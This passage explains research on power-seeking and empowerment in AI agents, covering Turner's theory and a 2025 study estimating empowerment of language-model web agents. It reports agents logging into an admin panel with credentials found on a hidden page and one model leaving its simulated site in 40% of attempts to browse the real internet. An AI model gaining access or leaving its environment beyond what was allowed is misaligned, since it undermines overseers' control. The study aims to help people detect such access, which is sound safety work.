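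Power also depends on what an agent can learn, as control does in the dangerous grid world. In another of their examples, going left gives access to two final states and going right to three. However, two of the three on the right can each be reached only by one particular action, and the number of possible actions has ten billion digits. In theory the agent has more power on the right, but in practice it will never find those actions, so it has more usable power on the left. At the start, an agent that acts at random has a power of 0.50. Its power rises to 0.75 when it can reach the three easy states, and would be 0.83 if it could reach all five. Gregor and colleagues' advice to seek control after learning likewise needs a limit on how much the agent could realistically learn.

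Real agents are rarely optimal, so Turner and Tadepalli (2022) extended the analysis to other ways of making decisions, including random choice and learning from experience. In 2023, Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an online post about the original theory. The note calls the post "correct in its narrow technical claims" but very unrealistic about the role of reward. This criticism reflects Turner's view that a trained network need not aim at reward.

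### Empowerment in language-model agents

Researchers have begun to measure empowerment in agents that act through text, such as language models that browse websites. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) estimates how much information an agent's action carries about its later observations, given its current one. This measures effective empowerment, the control the agent actually exercises.

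Counting states doesn't work well with text, because two different sentences may describe the same situation. The method instead converts each observation and action into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. It then learns two scores for how well a later observation fits the present one, one that takes the action into account and one that doesn't. The estimate is the average difference between the two scores. For example, if knowing the action makes a certain later page twice as likely, that page contributes 1 bit.

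Song and colleagues tested their estimates in two text-based games where they could calculate empowerment directly, and the two methods ranked states in nearly the same order (correlations of 0.80 to 0.94). An agent shut in by fixed boxes had very little empowerment, one with an open route had more, and one that could push the boxes had the most. When they removed the instruction to reason before acting, empowerment in a grid world fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits.

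On simulated websites, agents with more empowerment earned more task reward in three of four areas. The exception was shopping, where the agents could already move around the site well. Song and colleagues suspect that reasoning about prices was the harder part. The language models, such as GPT-4o, are now old, but the comparison is more about empowerment as a measure than about the models.

In one experiment, which resembles the choice between a pit and an open floor, an agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and log in before it could use a shop's administration panel. GPT-4o with a short memory succeeded in 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid login details had an average estimated empowerment of 0.27 bits, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones. (This approximation can be negative, although true mutual information can't.) The difference was clear for passwords but not statistically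 significant for usernames, which are no use without the right password. Song and colleagues suggest that such estimates could help people notice when an agent gains more access than they intended.

The agents received no reward for empowerment, so the login results don't show a drive to gain more options. High empowerment scores also don't always reflect useful control. On a set of discussion-forum tasks, one model scored well partly because it left the simulated site in 40% of its attempts and browsed the real internet. In a customer-service test where every model did badly, the smallest models had the highest empowerment. They made up many different invalid commands, and the varied error messages made their actions easy to identify.
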